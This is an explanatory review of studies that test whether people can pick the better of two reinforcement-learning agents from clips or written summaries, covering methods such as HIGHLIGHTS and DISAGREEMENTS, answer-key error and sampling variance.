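# Whether people can tell which of two AI agents performs better by watching them, and how often they guess

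## How people are tested on comparing two agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, for example to play a game, steer a robot, or complete a task with software tools. To test whether people can judge agents by watching them, researchers usually show participants recordings of two agents and ask which one performs better. Most of these tests have used computer games, because researchers can use the game's score to determine which answer is right.

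Later studies largely kept the format of the trial in *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018). Participants, hired online for $1.50, read the rules of Pac-Man and have to pass a quiz on them. Pac-Man earns 10 points for a small pellet and 50 for a large one, which also makes the ghosts edible for a while, at 200 points each. Participants then watch two short videos side by side, showing two different computer players in the same maze, with the score hidden. They choose the one they would like to play on their behalf, rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and write a brief reason. Each correct choice earns them 10 cents. Each participant sees nine pairs in random order, and which player appears on the left is also random.

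Researchers hide the score because participants could otherwise read the answer off the screen. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) used the same task in the Atari version of Pac-Man and also counted how often people guessed. They covered the lower part of the picture with black pixels to hide the score. No such mask removes every hint, since a half-empty maze still shows that the agent has been eating pellets. The bonus gives people a small incentive to look for the better player instead of the more entertaining one. Someone guessing at random on nine pairs would earn 45 cents on average, so careful watching can add at most another 45 cents. Researchers therefore also screen for carelessness. Huber and colleagues logged whether participants played and paused the videos, and dropped 11 of their 133 participants from the comparison task on that basis.

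### The terms

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In these trials, training ends before recording starts, so the videos show a fixed policy. The *return* is the total reward or score the agent collects over an episode, such as one full game, or over a shorter stretch. A *Q-value* is the agent's own estimate of the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. With a ghost to the left and a pellet to the right, a well-trained Pac-Man agent has a low Q-value for turning left and a high one for turning right. Some programs use Q-values to choose which moments of play to show viewers, and a badly trained agent's estimates can be badly wrong.

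A *clip* is a short recorded stretch of behaviour, and a *summary* is a small set of clips chosen to represent how the agent behaves. Each video in the 2018 trial was a summary of five clips, each 40 game steps long. Clips have no standard length. In a rating study described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the researchers allowed up to 200 steps because they found 50 too few for judging behaviour. Summaries can also be written, and the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries of agents with video ones.

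The question is a *forced choice*, so the participant must name one of the two agents and can't answer "not sure". *Accuracy* is the share of choices that name the better agent, and random guessing gives 50% on average. A single participant's score is weak evidence. Someone who guesses on nine pairs has about a 9% chance of getting seven or more right, and someone who guesses on three pairs, the number in the 2021 study, has a one in eight chance of a perfect score. Researchers therefore have to pool many participants to get a meaningful accuracy figure. They also collect the confidence ratings and written reasons, because a correct choice alone doesn't show whether the participant knew the answer or guessed.

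### Where the right answer comes from

To mark people's choices, researchers need a *ground truth*, a measured answer to which agent is better. They usually let each agent play many games and compare the average scores. The three players from 2018 had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The difference between two such averages is the *performance gap*. If the agents play against each other, researchers can instead run a tournament. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had six versions of a program play an enlarged tic-tac-toe (four in a row on a nine-by-four board), with every pair playing 1,000 games.

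An average from a limited number of games carries sampling error. If an agent's score varies from game to game with standard deviation *s*, and each agent plays *n* games, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s* × √(2/*n*). In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) averaged ten games per agent in Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Ten games are probably enough to show that their best agent, which averaged 110,000 points, was better than the other two, which averaged 55,000 and 50,000. But the 5,000-point gap between those two would exceed two standard errors only if the standard deviation were below about 5,600 points, roughly a tenth of the average. Frogger scores may vary more than that, in which case the averages don't reliably show which agent is better in one of the study's only three pairs.

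Mistakes in the answer key, the measured ranking of the two agents, pull viewers' measured accuracy towards 50%. Suppose a viewer picks the truly better agent with probability *a*, and the key has the order backwards with probability *q*, independently of the viewer's choice. The measured accuracy is then *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*. If the key is wrong in one case out of ten, a viewer who is right 80% of the time would score 74%, and a flawless viewer would score 90%. Huber and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2021 by recording 10,000 steps of play per agent and taking both the clips and the average score from that recording. Their key correctly identifies which agent scored more in the recording, but the other agent might score more in the long run.

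The problem is larger for agents built on language models, because their runs are expensive and vary a good deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. They calculate that detecting a true gap of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gap of 1 point about 36. Results on a single task vary even more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent with a language model 52 times each on one machine-learning problem. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and they estimate that telling the pairings apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

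Comparing methods of producing agents, rather than finished agents, adds another source of variation, because running a method again yields a different agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues for reporting intervals instead of averages alone when there are only a handful of training runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of runs needed to compare methods that improve language-model agents automatically. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 percentage points requires between 33 and 181 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark. For a gap of 6.6 points, two to six runs are enough.

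Running more games reduces sampling error but doesn't determine which measure of performance to use. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards and asked participants which agent in each pair should play for them to get more points, and which should play for them to survive longer. They based the correct answers on each agent's average score and average number of steps over 50 games. An agent that survives longer doesn't necessarily score more points, because an aggressive agent can make better use of the very high rewards for eating ghosts. A participant who equates long survival with good play may therefore get the points question wrong. The researchers also dropped one of the six questions because two of the agents had such similar survival times that they did not want to grade anyone on it.

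The choice of opponent can also change which of two agents does better, so "better" here means better against a particular set of opponents. In the tournament that Dodge and colleagues ran, the fourth-ranked agent beat the fifth-ranked agent by 592 games to 408. But against an opponent that moved at random, the fifth-ranked agent won 81.4% of 1,000 games and the fourth-ranked agent won only 73.0%. That difference is more than four times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

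Outside games, there may be no agreed measure of which agent performs better. Amitai and Amir give the example of self-driving cars, where some buyers put safety far above everything else and others would give up a little of it to arrive sooner. A researcher can count collisions and measure average speed, but someone has to decide how to weigh safety against speed before either car can be scored as the right answer.

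### Performance, preference and difference

It is easy to confuse asking people which agent performs better with asking which one they prefer, because both tasks can show the same two videos and ask for one click. If people answer sincerely, only their judgement of performance can be wrong.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much people's preferences between agents can differ from the agents' performance. Their participants played a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets for a joint score. After a round with each of two agents, they had to say which they preferred. One of the five agents ignored what its human partner was doing. It collected more points for itself than any other agent, and its teams also had the highest joint scores when targets were scarce. Participants chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce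 and 23% when they were plentiful. Many complained that it was a poor teammate. These choices shouldn't be counted as errors, because participants weren't asked which agent scored more.

The question in the Pac-Man trial falls between the two. Huber and colleagues chose the "play on your behalf" wording in 2021 as an indirect measure of trust, because a person who hands over the game shows which agent they consider more reliable. The bonus makes it a question about performance, but only if the participant understands that "correct" means the higher score. Someone who picks a cautious player because they would feel easier leaving the game to it has answered the question as written, but still loses 10 cents if that player scores lower.

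Instructions can also turn a preference task into a test of judging performance. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), participants compared simulated robots by a stated criterion, with the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker for close cases. The researchers could therefore count errors, which makes the participants' choices performance judgements, although the field usually calls them preferences.

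People may be able to describe how two agents differ without being able to pick the better one. Amitai and Amir define a disagreement as a situation in which two policies choose different actions. Agents can disagree constantly and still earn the same return, as when one driver safely overtakes on the left and the other safely overtakes on the right. Noticing that difference doesn't help a viewer rank them. One agent can also be much better than the other while the clips show both doing the same sensible thing, which gives even an attentive viewer no basis for choosing. Amitai and Amir tested the two questions in separate experiments. In Frogger, they asked which agent was better and took the correct answers from game scores. For agents driving on a simulated highway, they asked which of two showed a given trait more strongly and took the correct answers from the rewards used to train them.

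### Who needs such judgements

People only need to watch videos to find out which agent is better when the score is missing, incomplete, or measures something other than what they care about. But researchers can only check people's judgements where a trustworthy score exists, so they hope that what they learn in Pac-Man holds elsewhere.

The standard example of someone who needs to compare agents is a buyer. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) describes people choosing between interchangeable assistants such as Siri and Alexa, users deciding how much a system may do without asking, and operators of search-and-rescue robots who may have to pick one of several control programs during a crisis. Identifying only the best option may not be enough, as Dodge and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary car buyer who finds that the best car is too expensive or arrives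 too late, and needs to know which comes second.

Developers compare versions of their own agents, and a change to the reward can alter behaviour in unintended ways. In healthcare, one of the fields Amitai and Amir mention, it is often unclear what the reward should be, so a higher return does not necessarily mean the new version is better. Watching both versions is one way to find out how the change affected the agent's behaviour.

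Some people's comparisons are used as training data. A *reward model* is a program that learns from many human choices to score behaviour, and developers then train an agent to earn high scores from it. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), participants saw pairs of robot trajectories, some across a tabletop and some over open ground, and chose the one they preferred in each pair so that the system could infer a reward. Participants in the 2025 study of simulated robots gave such feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool. This pace leaves little time to study any one pair, and the reward model learns from mistaken choices along with the rest.

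## Choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir's participants judged each Pac-Man player from only 200 steps of its play. Longer recordings might not have helped, because much of what an agent does is dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, for example, and viewers who lose interest can miss the few moments that matter. Researchers therefore have to select footage, and their selection can change which agent looks better.

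The simplest way to select clips is at random, but a handful of random clips gives little information. Suppose one agent makes a visible mistake in 5% of clips and another makes one in 20%. If a viewer sees five random clips of each, the worse agent makes more mistakes about 57% of the time, and the better agent makes more about 8% of the time. In the remaining 34% or so, the two make the same number, so even a viewer who counts perfectly can't use the counts to choose between them. Programs that select clips try to show more informative moments in the same number of clips.

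### How HIGHLIGHTS picks clips

Amir and Amir's program, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for moments when the choice of action matters a great deal. A driver choosing between two streets that lead to the same place in the same time faces an unimportant decision. Deciding whether to leave the highway is more important, because missing the exit means a long detour. The program measures this with the agent's own Q-values. The importance of a state *s* (the exact situation at one step) is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

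*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), taken over all actions *a*.

With the settings from the 2018 experiments, the program works as follows.

1. It runs the trained agent through 50 simulated games, always keeping the latest 40 steps in memory.
2. At each step it computes the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. Once the summary is full, a new state gets in only if it is more important than the least important one already there, which it replaces.
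4. The program saves each chosen state with the 29 steps before it and the 10 after, so that viewers see how the situation arose and what came of it.
5. After choosing a state, it considers no new ones for 50 steps, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

Under the last rule, if the program includes a fairly important moment, it can't choose a far more important one 20 steps later, and the clip ends too early to show it. A version that first stored all the games could rank every moment before choosing. Amir and Amir note that their program would be easy to adapt this way, but they preferred a single pass because it needs less time and memory.

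A small example shows how the scores work. The Q-values below are invented, and Pac-Man has three possible moves at each moment.

| Moment | Q-values of the three moves | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quiet corridor with pellets all around | 52, 50, 49 | 3 | 2 |
| B: ghost right beside Pac-Man, two ways out | 60, 55, 5 | 55 | 5 |
| C: almost the same scene as B, a little later | 58, 54, 6 | 52 | 4 |
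| D: corridor with a large pellet one step away | 90, 50, 48 | 42 | 40 |

Suppose the summary has room for two clips and the moments come in this order, far enough apart for the program to consider each one. HIGHLIGHTS first takes A and B. C then replaces A because it scores 52 and A scores only 3. D scores 42, too low to replace C. The viewer sees two nearly identical escapes and doesn't find out whether this player goes after large pellets.

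Amir and Amir wrote a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to address this repetition. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. In the example, the program compares C with B and leaves C out, because C's importance is 52 and B's is 55. It compares D with A, since both show a corridor with no ghost nearby. D's importance is 42 and A's is 3, so D replaces A. The summary then holds one escape and one large pellet. This method requires a way to measure how similar two states are, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe them.

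HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has become a common starting point for other methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists some that add information to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's clips, such as a map of what the agent attends to or a breakdown of the rewards it expects.

The importance score has changed too. Amir and Amir noted that subtracting the worst Q-value makes little sense when an agent has many possible actions, because nearly every state then includes some absurd action that the agent would never take. In their Frogger study, Amitai and Amir instead subtracted the second-best Q-value from the best, a measure they credit to Huber and colleagues. With this score, shown in the last column of the table, D now comes first by a wide margin because only one move takes the large pellet. B scores barely more than the quiet corridor because either way out will do. B's low score isn't obviously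 an improvement for someone judging the player, since a bad player would still die there. Amitai and Amir used only the newer score, so we can't tell from their study whether it leads people to better choices.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Amir and Amir compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of choosing clips. One took the first five clips of play, much as if a viewer had watched until they ran out of time, and the other took five at random. Forty people each judged all three pairs of players with all three kinds of summary, which gives 120 choices per method. A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the first-five method with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

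The results are *odds ratios*. The odds are the number of correct choices for each wrong one, and the ratio is the odds with one method divided by the odds with another. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, their odds would be 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.38 would then mean odds of about 3.6 to 1, or 78% accuracy, and a ratio of 3.06 would mean about 82% accuracy.

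| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio | Pairs with a significant difference (by games of training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against first-seen clips | 12.09 | All three |
| First (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 | 400 against 2,000 |
| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 | All three |
| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 | All three |
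| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2 (for the one pair listed) | 200 against 400 |

The advantage over random clips is more convincing because it appeared at a similar size in two different groups of participants. The much larger ratio of 12.09 is probably due in large part to how bad the first-seen clips were. They misled people most when comparing the players trained for 200 and 2,000 games, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect that the better player took more risks early on, since participants often described it as risky. Its opening clips also left out its main skill, which was escaping the ghosts and then eating a large pellet so that it could eat them. The HIGHLIGHTS clips and some of the random ones showed this skill.

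That failure may be partly due to chance. The random clips could differ between participants, but each player seems to have had only one first-seen summary. If the best player's first game happened to open badly, everyone saw that opening. Other games might have produced a less misleading summary, although any summary made this way would still miss whatever the agent does later.

Enforcing diversity helped participants judge the closest pair, the players trained for 200 and 400 games. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries showed a ghost catching the weaker player and the stronger player eating ghosts, and participants often mentioned these events when they explained their choices. Plain HIGHLIGHTS did worse on this pair in the second experiment than in the first, which might have exaggerated the benefit of diversity, but the difference between the two methods remained significant when Amir and Amir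 combined the data from both experiments.

Participants also compared two summaries of the same player and rated which was more helpful for assessing it. They tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS to both simpler methods, but the preference was significant only for the best player. One explanation is that a player with few skills has little to show, so its summaries look similar however the clips are chosen. Amir and Amir also offer the explanation that the two weaker players had less accurate Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS chose worse clips for them.

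### Relying on the agent's own estimates

This second explanation points to a basic weakness of HIGHLIGHTS. It uses the agent's own Q-values to choose important moments, and a bad agent may be bad because those values are wrong. In moment B of the example, the ghost is right beside Pac-Man, and a well-trained player gives the move towards it a value of 5. A poorly trained player might give that move 50, which would reduce the importance of the moment from 55 to 10. The program would then probably leave the moment out, even though this is where the player is most likely to die, so the viewer would see fewer of the weak player's worst mistakes.

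The 2018 results suggest that the problem doesn't always make the summaries useless. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the least-trained player still showed it getting caught, and HIGHLIGHTS still beat random clips on pairs that included this player. But the three players differed only in training time. An agent trained for a long time on the wrong reward could have precise and confident Q-values that don't reflect what people care about. Amir and Amir suggest pooling the importance scores of several agents, so that one agent's errors don't determine what viewers see.

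Even with perfect Q-values, a summary of important moments doesn't show how often those moments occur. An escape from a ghost looks the same whether the player gets into trouble once a game or twenty times. Amir and Amir acknowledge that viewers may give single events too much or too little weight, and suggest that summaries convey how likely each situation is.

### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

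*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) tested a wider range of moments, using three Frogger players. The "optimised" player reached level 4.6 on average. The "high-vision" player noticed cars from too far away and became so cautious that it often ran out of moves, reaching only level 2.0. During training, the "fear-water" player had received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200. It learned never to jump towards the logs, so it never finished the first level.

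The researchers chose clips by four properties:

- how often the agent had been in a situation;
- how consistently it took the same action there;
- whether it valued the situation at least as highly as anything that could come next (a good moment), or no more highly than anything that could come next (a bad moment);
- whether the situation belonged to a sequence leading from a bad moment to a good one.

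They made eleven kinds of summary from these. Most had four clips of about five seconds each. The sequence summary was a single clip of up to about 19 seconds, and another kind had six clips, one for each type of moment.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, with all three players side by side and the score hidden. Participants rated how much they agreed that each player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help to improve. They were not asked to pick a winner. The researchers measured how far the pattern of ratings across the three players differed from the pattern of the players' real performance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible mismatch).

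| Moments shown | Mismatch on "can reach advanced levels" | Mismatch on "needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistent action | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Good and bad | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sequence from bad to good | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistent action | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Consistent and inconsistent action | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Good only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| One of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
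| Bad only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent only | 0.92 | 0.03 |

About 42 people saw each kind of summary, so small differences in the table mean little. A mismatch of 0.92 is possible only if viewers rated some other player above the best one, and Sequeira and Gervasio trace it to the optimised and high-vision players. Rare moments therefore seem to have made the overcautious frog look better than the optimised one. Frequent moments gave an excellent match on the first question but a very poor one on the second, where viewers apparently thought the high-vision player needed more help than the fear-water player. Combining frequent and infrequent moments worked well on both questions.

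Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good moments or only bad ones misleads people. Their results on ranking agents support this more strongly for bad moments. Every agent fails sometimes, so a summary of only failures makes all agents look equally bad. Viewers of these summaries underrated the optimised player and thought the fear-water player's problems were much like the other players'. Viewers ranked the players fairly well from summaries of good moments, and better still from summaries of consistent behaviour, which also tend to show an agent at its best.

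Seeing only good moments misled people more when they judged a player on its own. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, ratings of how far the high-vision player could progress were off by 0.95 when people saw only good moments and by 0.48 when they saw only bad ones. Viewers of the good moments also had little idea where this player spent its time, because the four successes they saw didn't show the long waits between them. A buyer choosing between two agents might therefore manage with clips of each at its best, at least when the agents differ as much as these three, but a developer trying to find out what is wrong with an agent would need more than that.

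Showing more kinds of moments didn't help. The summary with one clip of each type was longer than most of the others, but it gave a poor match and left people least confident in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused viewers, and note that half of the clips showed situations that were rare or where the agent had no settled response. The single-sequence summary had only one clip but did much better, probably because viewers could follow a player from a difficulty to its resolution.

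Participants in the study also marked the parts of the game in which each player needed practice. Their answers about the fear-water player matched the answer key poorly with every kind of summary, but this finding deserves less weight because the key was based on where each player died. The fear-water player never died in the river because it never entered it, so participants who sensibly answered that it needed practice crossing the river were marked wrong.

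### Choosing examples by what viewers will infer

The methods described so far all select moments with some notable property. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) instead chose examples based on how a viewer might generalise from them. A viewer might infer the agent's goal and use it to predict what the agent would do elsewhere, or might simply expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. For each assumption, a program chose the examples from which such a viewer could best reconstruct the agent's policy.

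In computer simulations, examples chosen for one kind of viewer generally worked less well for the other. The researchers then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in a grid maze or a simulation of HIV treatment. People seemed to reason differently in the two settings, so no single set of examples is likely to suit every task. The study doesn't show which examples would help people pick the better of two agents, because a viewer could learn to predict one agent's actions perfectly and still not know whether the other performs better.

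### Written summaries

A written summary can cover far more of an agent's behaviour than five clips can. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a program turned 50 recorded games into plain descriptions of what the agent saw and did at each step. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then wrote ten summaries of these descriptions, and the program kept one that was neither the most generic nor the most specific. The version published in 2026, *From Actions to Words*, adds a way to summarise long records in stages. In that version, specialists who had watched the agents confirmed about 84% of the points in the summaries, counting partial matches as half.

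In the user study, 192 people compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One succeeded 93% of the time, a short-sighted one succeeded 77% of the time, and one that moved at random never succeeded. After watching a two-minute video of an agent, 75.5% of participants thought the text described its behaviour better than the highlights did.

The test of understanding was a matching task in which participants saw a written or video summary and had to decide which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Participants did better than random guessing with both kinds of summary. Admoni and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on any of the three questions, and the odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39 didn't consistently favor either format. But the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Working back from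 the reported test gives a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.6 for the first ratio.

The study doesn't show whether text helps people pick the better agent, because participants weren't asked to pick one. Viewers can match a summary to a video just by recognising the agent's habits. If the summary describes a frog that waits by the road, a viewer can find the video of that frog without knowing whether waiting is a good strategy.

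Testing whether people can choose the better agent from written summaries would also need care, because the summaries can reveal how well an agent scored. The program's records include the reward collected so far, and according to its summary, the most successful agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps with nearly the highest possible reward. People could choose between agents by comparing these numbers, as they could if a video showed the score.

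### A recent test of picking the better policy

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to pick the better of two policies. The agent moved around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants learned how the scoring worked, watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then offered them a new policy, whichever of several pre-trained candidates best matched their corrections. They could accept it or keep the old one, and they knew the new one might be worse. Each person did this five times, and the analysis covers 280 people.

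Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side on one board. The first group saw the board on which they had just corrected the agent, the second saw a random board, and the third saw a board chosen to maximize the difference between the two policies' scores. A fourth group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. The better policy was the one with the higher average score over 18 boards.

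People who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better policy significantly more often than any other group. The benefit was clearest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The latter group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing and accepted most of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people habitually assuming that feedback helps. That assumption would often have been right, since 65% of the updates in the automatic group did improve the average score.

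When an update was helpful, people who saw the familiar board correctly judged which policy was better *on that board* 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference. The people who saw the familiar board were wrong to assume that the same policy would be better elsewhere. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, with average ratings of 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the other, so asking viewers whether a demonstration was helpful would not have revealed the problem.

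Solomon and colleagues' result is good evidence that the choice of situation affects people's accuracy, because all three groups watched the same kind of side-by-side comparison. But their way of choosing the board is hard to use where people's judgement is most needed. The program needs both policies' scores on a board to find the difference between them, and a developer who has those scores for enough boards can average them without asking anyone to watch. The board with the largest difference may also be an exception. If one policy is ahead by a point on 17 boards and behind by ten on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but the viewer would see only the eighteenth board, where it does worse.

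## Showing both agents in the same situation

The people in Solomon and colleagues' study could see what two policies did on the same board. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries can't, because the program chooses each agent's clips without regard to the other agent. Amitai and Amir explain that this makes comparison difficult because two competent agents will probably rate the same moments as important, such as a narrow escape or the last jump to the goal, and make the same good move there. Their summaries then look alike, even if the agents play differently the rest of the time. If the summaries happen to show different moments, viewers have to compare one frog crossing a road with another riding a log, and can't tell what either would have done in the other's place.

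Amitai and Amir wrote a program, DISAGREEMENTS, that looks for moments when two agents would act differently and shows what happens after each choice.

### How DISAGREEMENTS works

The program finds and ranks these disagreements as follows.

1. One agent, the Leader, plays a simulated game as usual.
2. At every step, the program checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do in the same state. Both agents always pick the action with their highest Q-value.
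3. If the actions differ, the program saves the game and lets the Disagreer play on alone for *h* steps, recording where it ends up.
4. The program rewinds the game to the saved state, and the Leader continues with its own choice until the next disagreement.
5. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the program repeats the process.
6. The program ranks the disagreements and makes a video of the top five for each assignment of roles, leaving out clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state.

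In Frogger, *h* was 5 and each clip lasted ten steps: four before the disagreement, the disagreement itself and five after it. Both agents appear on the same screen. Swapping roles matters because the Leader's moves determine which situations come up. If the Leader never goes near the river, for example, viewers won't see how the other agent would cross it.

To rank disagreements, the program compares the states that the two agents reach after *h* steps. Amitai and Amir considered it less reliable to measure how strongly the agents disagree at the start, because they may each be sure that the other is wrong and still end up in the same place a few steps later. Different agents' Q-values can also be on different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

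*Q*′ = (*Q* − min *Q*) / (max *Q* − min *Q*),

where the minimum and maximum cover all of that agent's estimates. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and *V*(*s*) is the sum of the two agents' values. The importance of a disagreement is then

|*V*(last state of the Leader) − *V*(last state of the Disagreer)|.

Suppose agent A's Q-values run from −100 to 300 and agent B's run from 0 to 80. At the river, A jumps onto a log and B waits on the bank. Five steps later, A's highest Q-value is 260 for its own position and 100 for B's position. Rescaling each agent's range to 0–1 turns these into 0.90 and 0.50. B's highest Q-value is 60 for A's position and 36 for its own, or 0.75 and 0.45 after rescaling. The table adds two other invented disagreements.

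| Disagreement | Value of A's last state (to A + to B) | Value of B's last state (to A + to B) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jumps onto a log, B waits on the bank | 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The frogs pass a car on different sides | 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.05 |
| The frogs head for different logs, and each agent rates its own position far higher | 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40 | 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 | 0 |

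The river disagreement comes first because both agents rate A's position higher. This suits a viewer who wants to know which agent is better, since even B's own estimates favor A's position. But the last row shows that the formula can give zero weight to a scene where the agents' estimates completely conflict. If A is right about the logs and B is badly wrong, the program would leave out a very informative scene.

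The rescaling is also sensitive to extreme estimates. If A had once given some action away from the river a Q-value of 1,900, its two values at the river would shrink to 0.18 and 0.10, and the importance of that disagreement would fall from 0.70 to 0.38. B's Q-values would then count for much more than A's.

### The Frogger experiment

Amitai and Amir tested the program with 74 people, whom they paid $3 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. They randomly assigned each person to HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS summaries and dropped anyone who finished too quickly to have watched the videos properly. Each person judged all three pairs of Frogger agents, in random order, and could replay the videos freely. The agents were an expert, one with limited vision that detected cars later, and one with half as much training as the others.

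People in the HIGHLIGHTS group saw one video of each agent. People in the DISAGREEMENTS group also saw two videos per pair of agents, but each video showed both agents. The first agent led in one video and the second led in the other.

The DISAGREEMENTS group chose the better agent more often in every pair. Amitai and Amir report the effects as rank-biserial correlations, which for right-or-wrong answers equal the difference between the two groups' success rates.

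| Pair (average scores) | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (110,000) against limited vision (55,000) | 49 percentage points | 0.000016 |
| Expert (110,000) against less trained (50,000) | 49 percentage points | 0.000017 |
| Limited vision (55,000) against less trained (50,000) | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

These differences also limit how well the HIGHLIGHTS group can have done. Even if everyone in the other group had picked the expert, at most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group could have done so in either of the expert's pairs. The true figure was probably lower, because scores of 100% and 51% would have given a p-value less than a tenth of the reported one if the groups were of similar size. So people who watched separate summaries did no better than chance, and probably worse, even though the expert scored twice as much as its rivals. The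 clips must have hidden its advantage or made it look like a weakness.

The last pair is harder to interpret because each agent's average comes from ten games, which may not be enough to tell which agent is better. The 24-point advantage shows that the two kinds of summary led people to different choices, but it is an improvement only if the answer key is right about this pair.

Amitai and Amir had checked beforehand that HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people compare Frogger agents with very different levels of skill. In the main study, all three agents played decently, and the expert's summary happened to include a clip in which its frog looked indecisive, which many participants held against it. Two of the three pairs used that summary, so their results aren't independent evidence. The p-values reflect how much participants varied, but don't measure how much the result would change with another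 set of clips. A different selection of clips from the same expert might have produced a much smaller difference between the methods.

The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the DISAGREEMENTS videos helped. The program selected different moments, put both agents on one screen and showed each agent in ten clips instead of five. Amitai and Amir also slowed the joint videos so that viewers could follow two frogs at once. Any of these changes might explain part of the improvement. Participants' impressions don't help settle this, because the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in satisfaction with the summaries.

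### Is it enough to show the same situation?

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) separates two of these explanations. Participants watched pairs of simulated robots cross a crowd of ten pedestrians to reach a goal. The robots were three snapshots of one agent at different stages of training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. Both robots in a pair always faced the same crowd, and the two conditions differed only in how the crowd's movements were chosen. In one, the pedestrians moved at random. In the other, a search program looked for movements that would make the two robots behave as differently as possible.

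The search program tries many sequences of crowd movements and returns to the promising ones. It scores each sequence in two parts:

- at every step, the sum of the squared differences between the robots' actions;
- at the end, if a robot has reached the goal, the sum of the squared differences between the robots' final states.

The second part is necessary because two robots could take different actions at every step and still stay side by side, for example if one sways left and then right while the other sways right and then left.

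Forty people made a total of 120 choices between two robots with each method. With crowds found by the program's search, they picked the better robot in 114 cases (95%). With random crowds, they did so in 65 (54%), close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also ranked all three robots after watching a video of each pair. They got the whole order right 65% of the time with the search's crowds and 30% with random ones, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

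Showing two agents in the same situation therefore doesn't help much unless the situation brings out a difference between them. This agrees with Solomon and colleagues' results, where people who saw two policies side by side on a familiar board accepted most of the harmful updates. The choice of moments probably also explains much of the advantage in Frogger.

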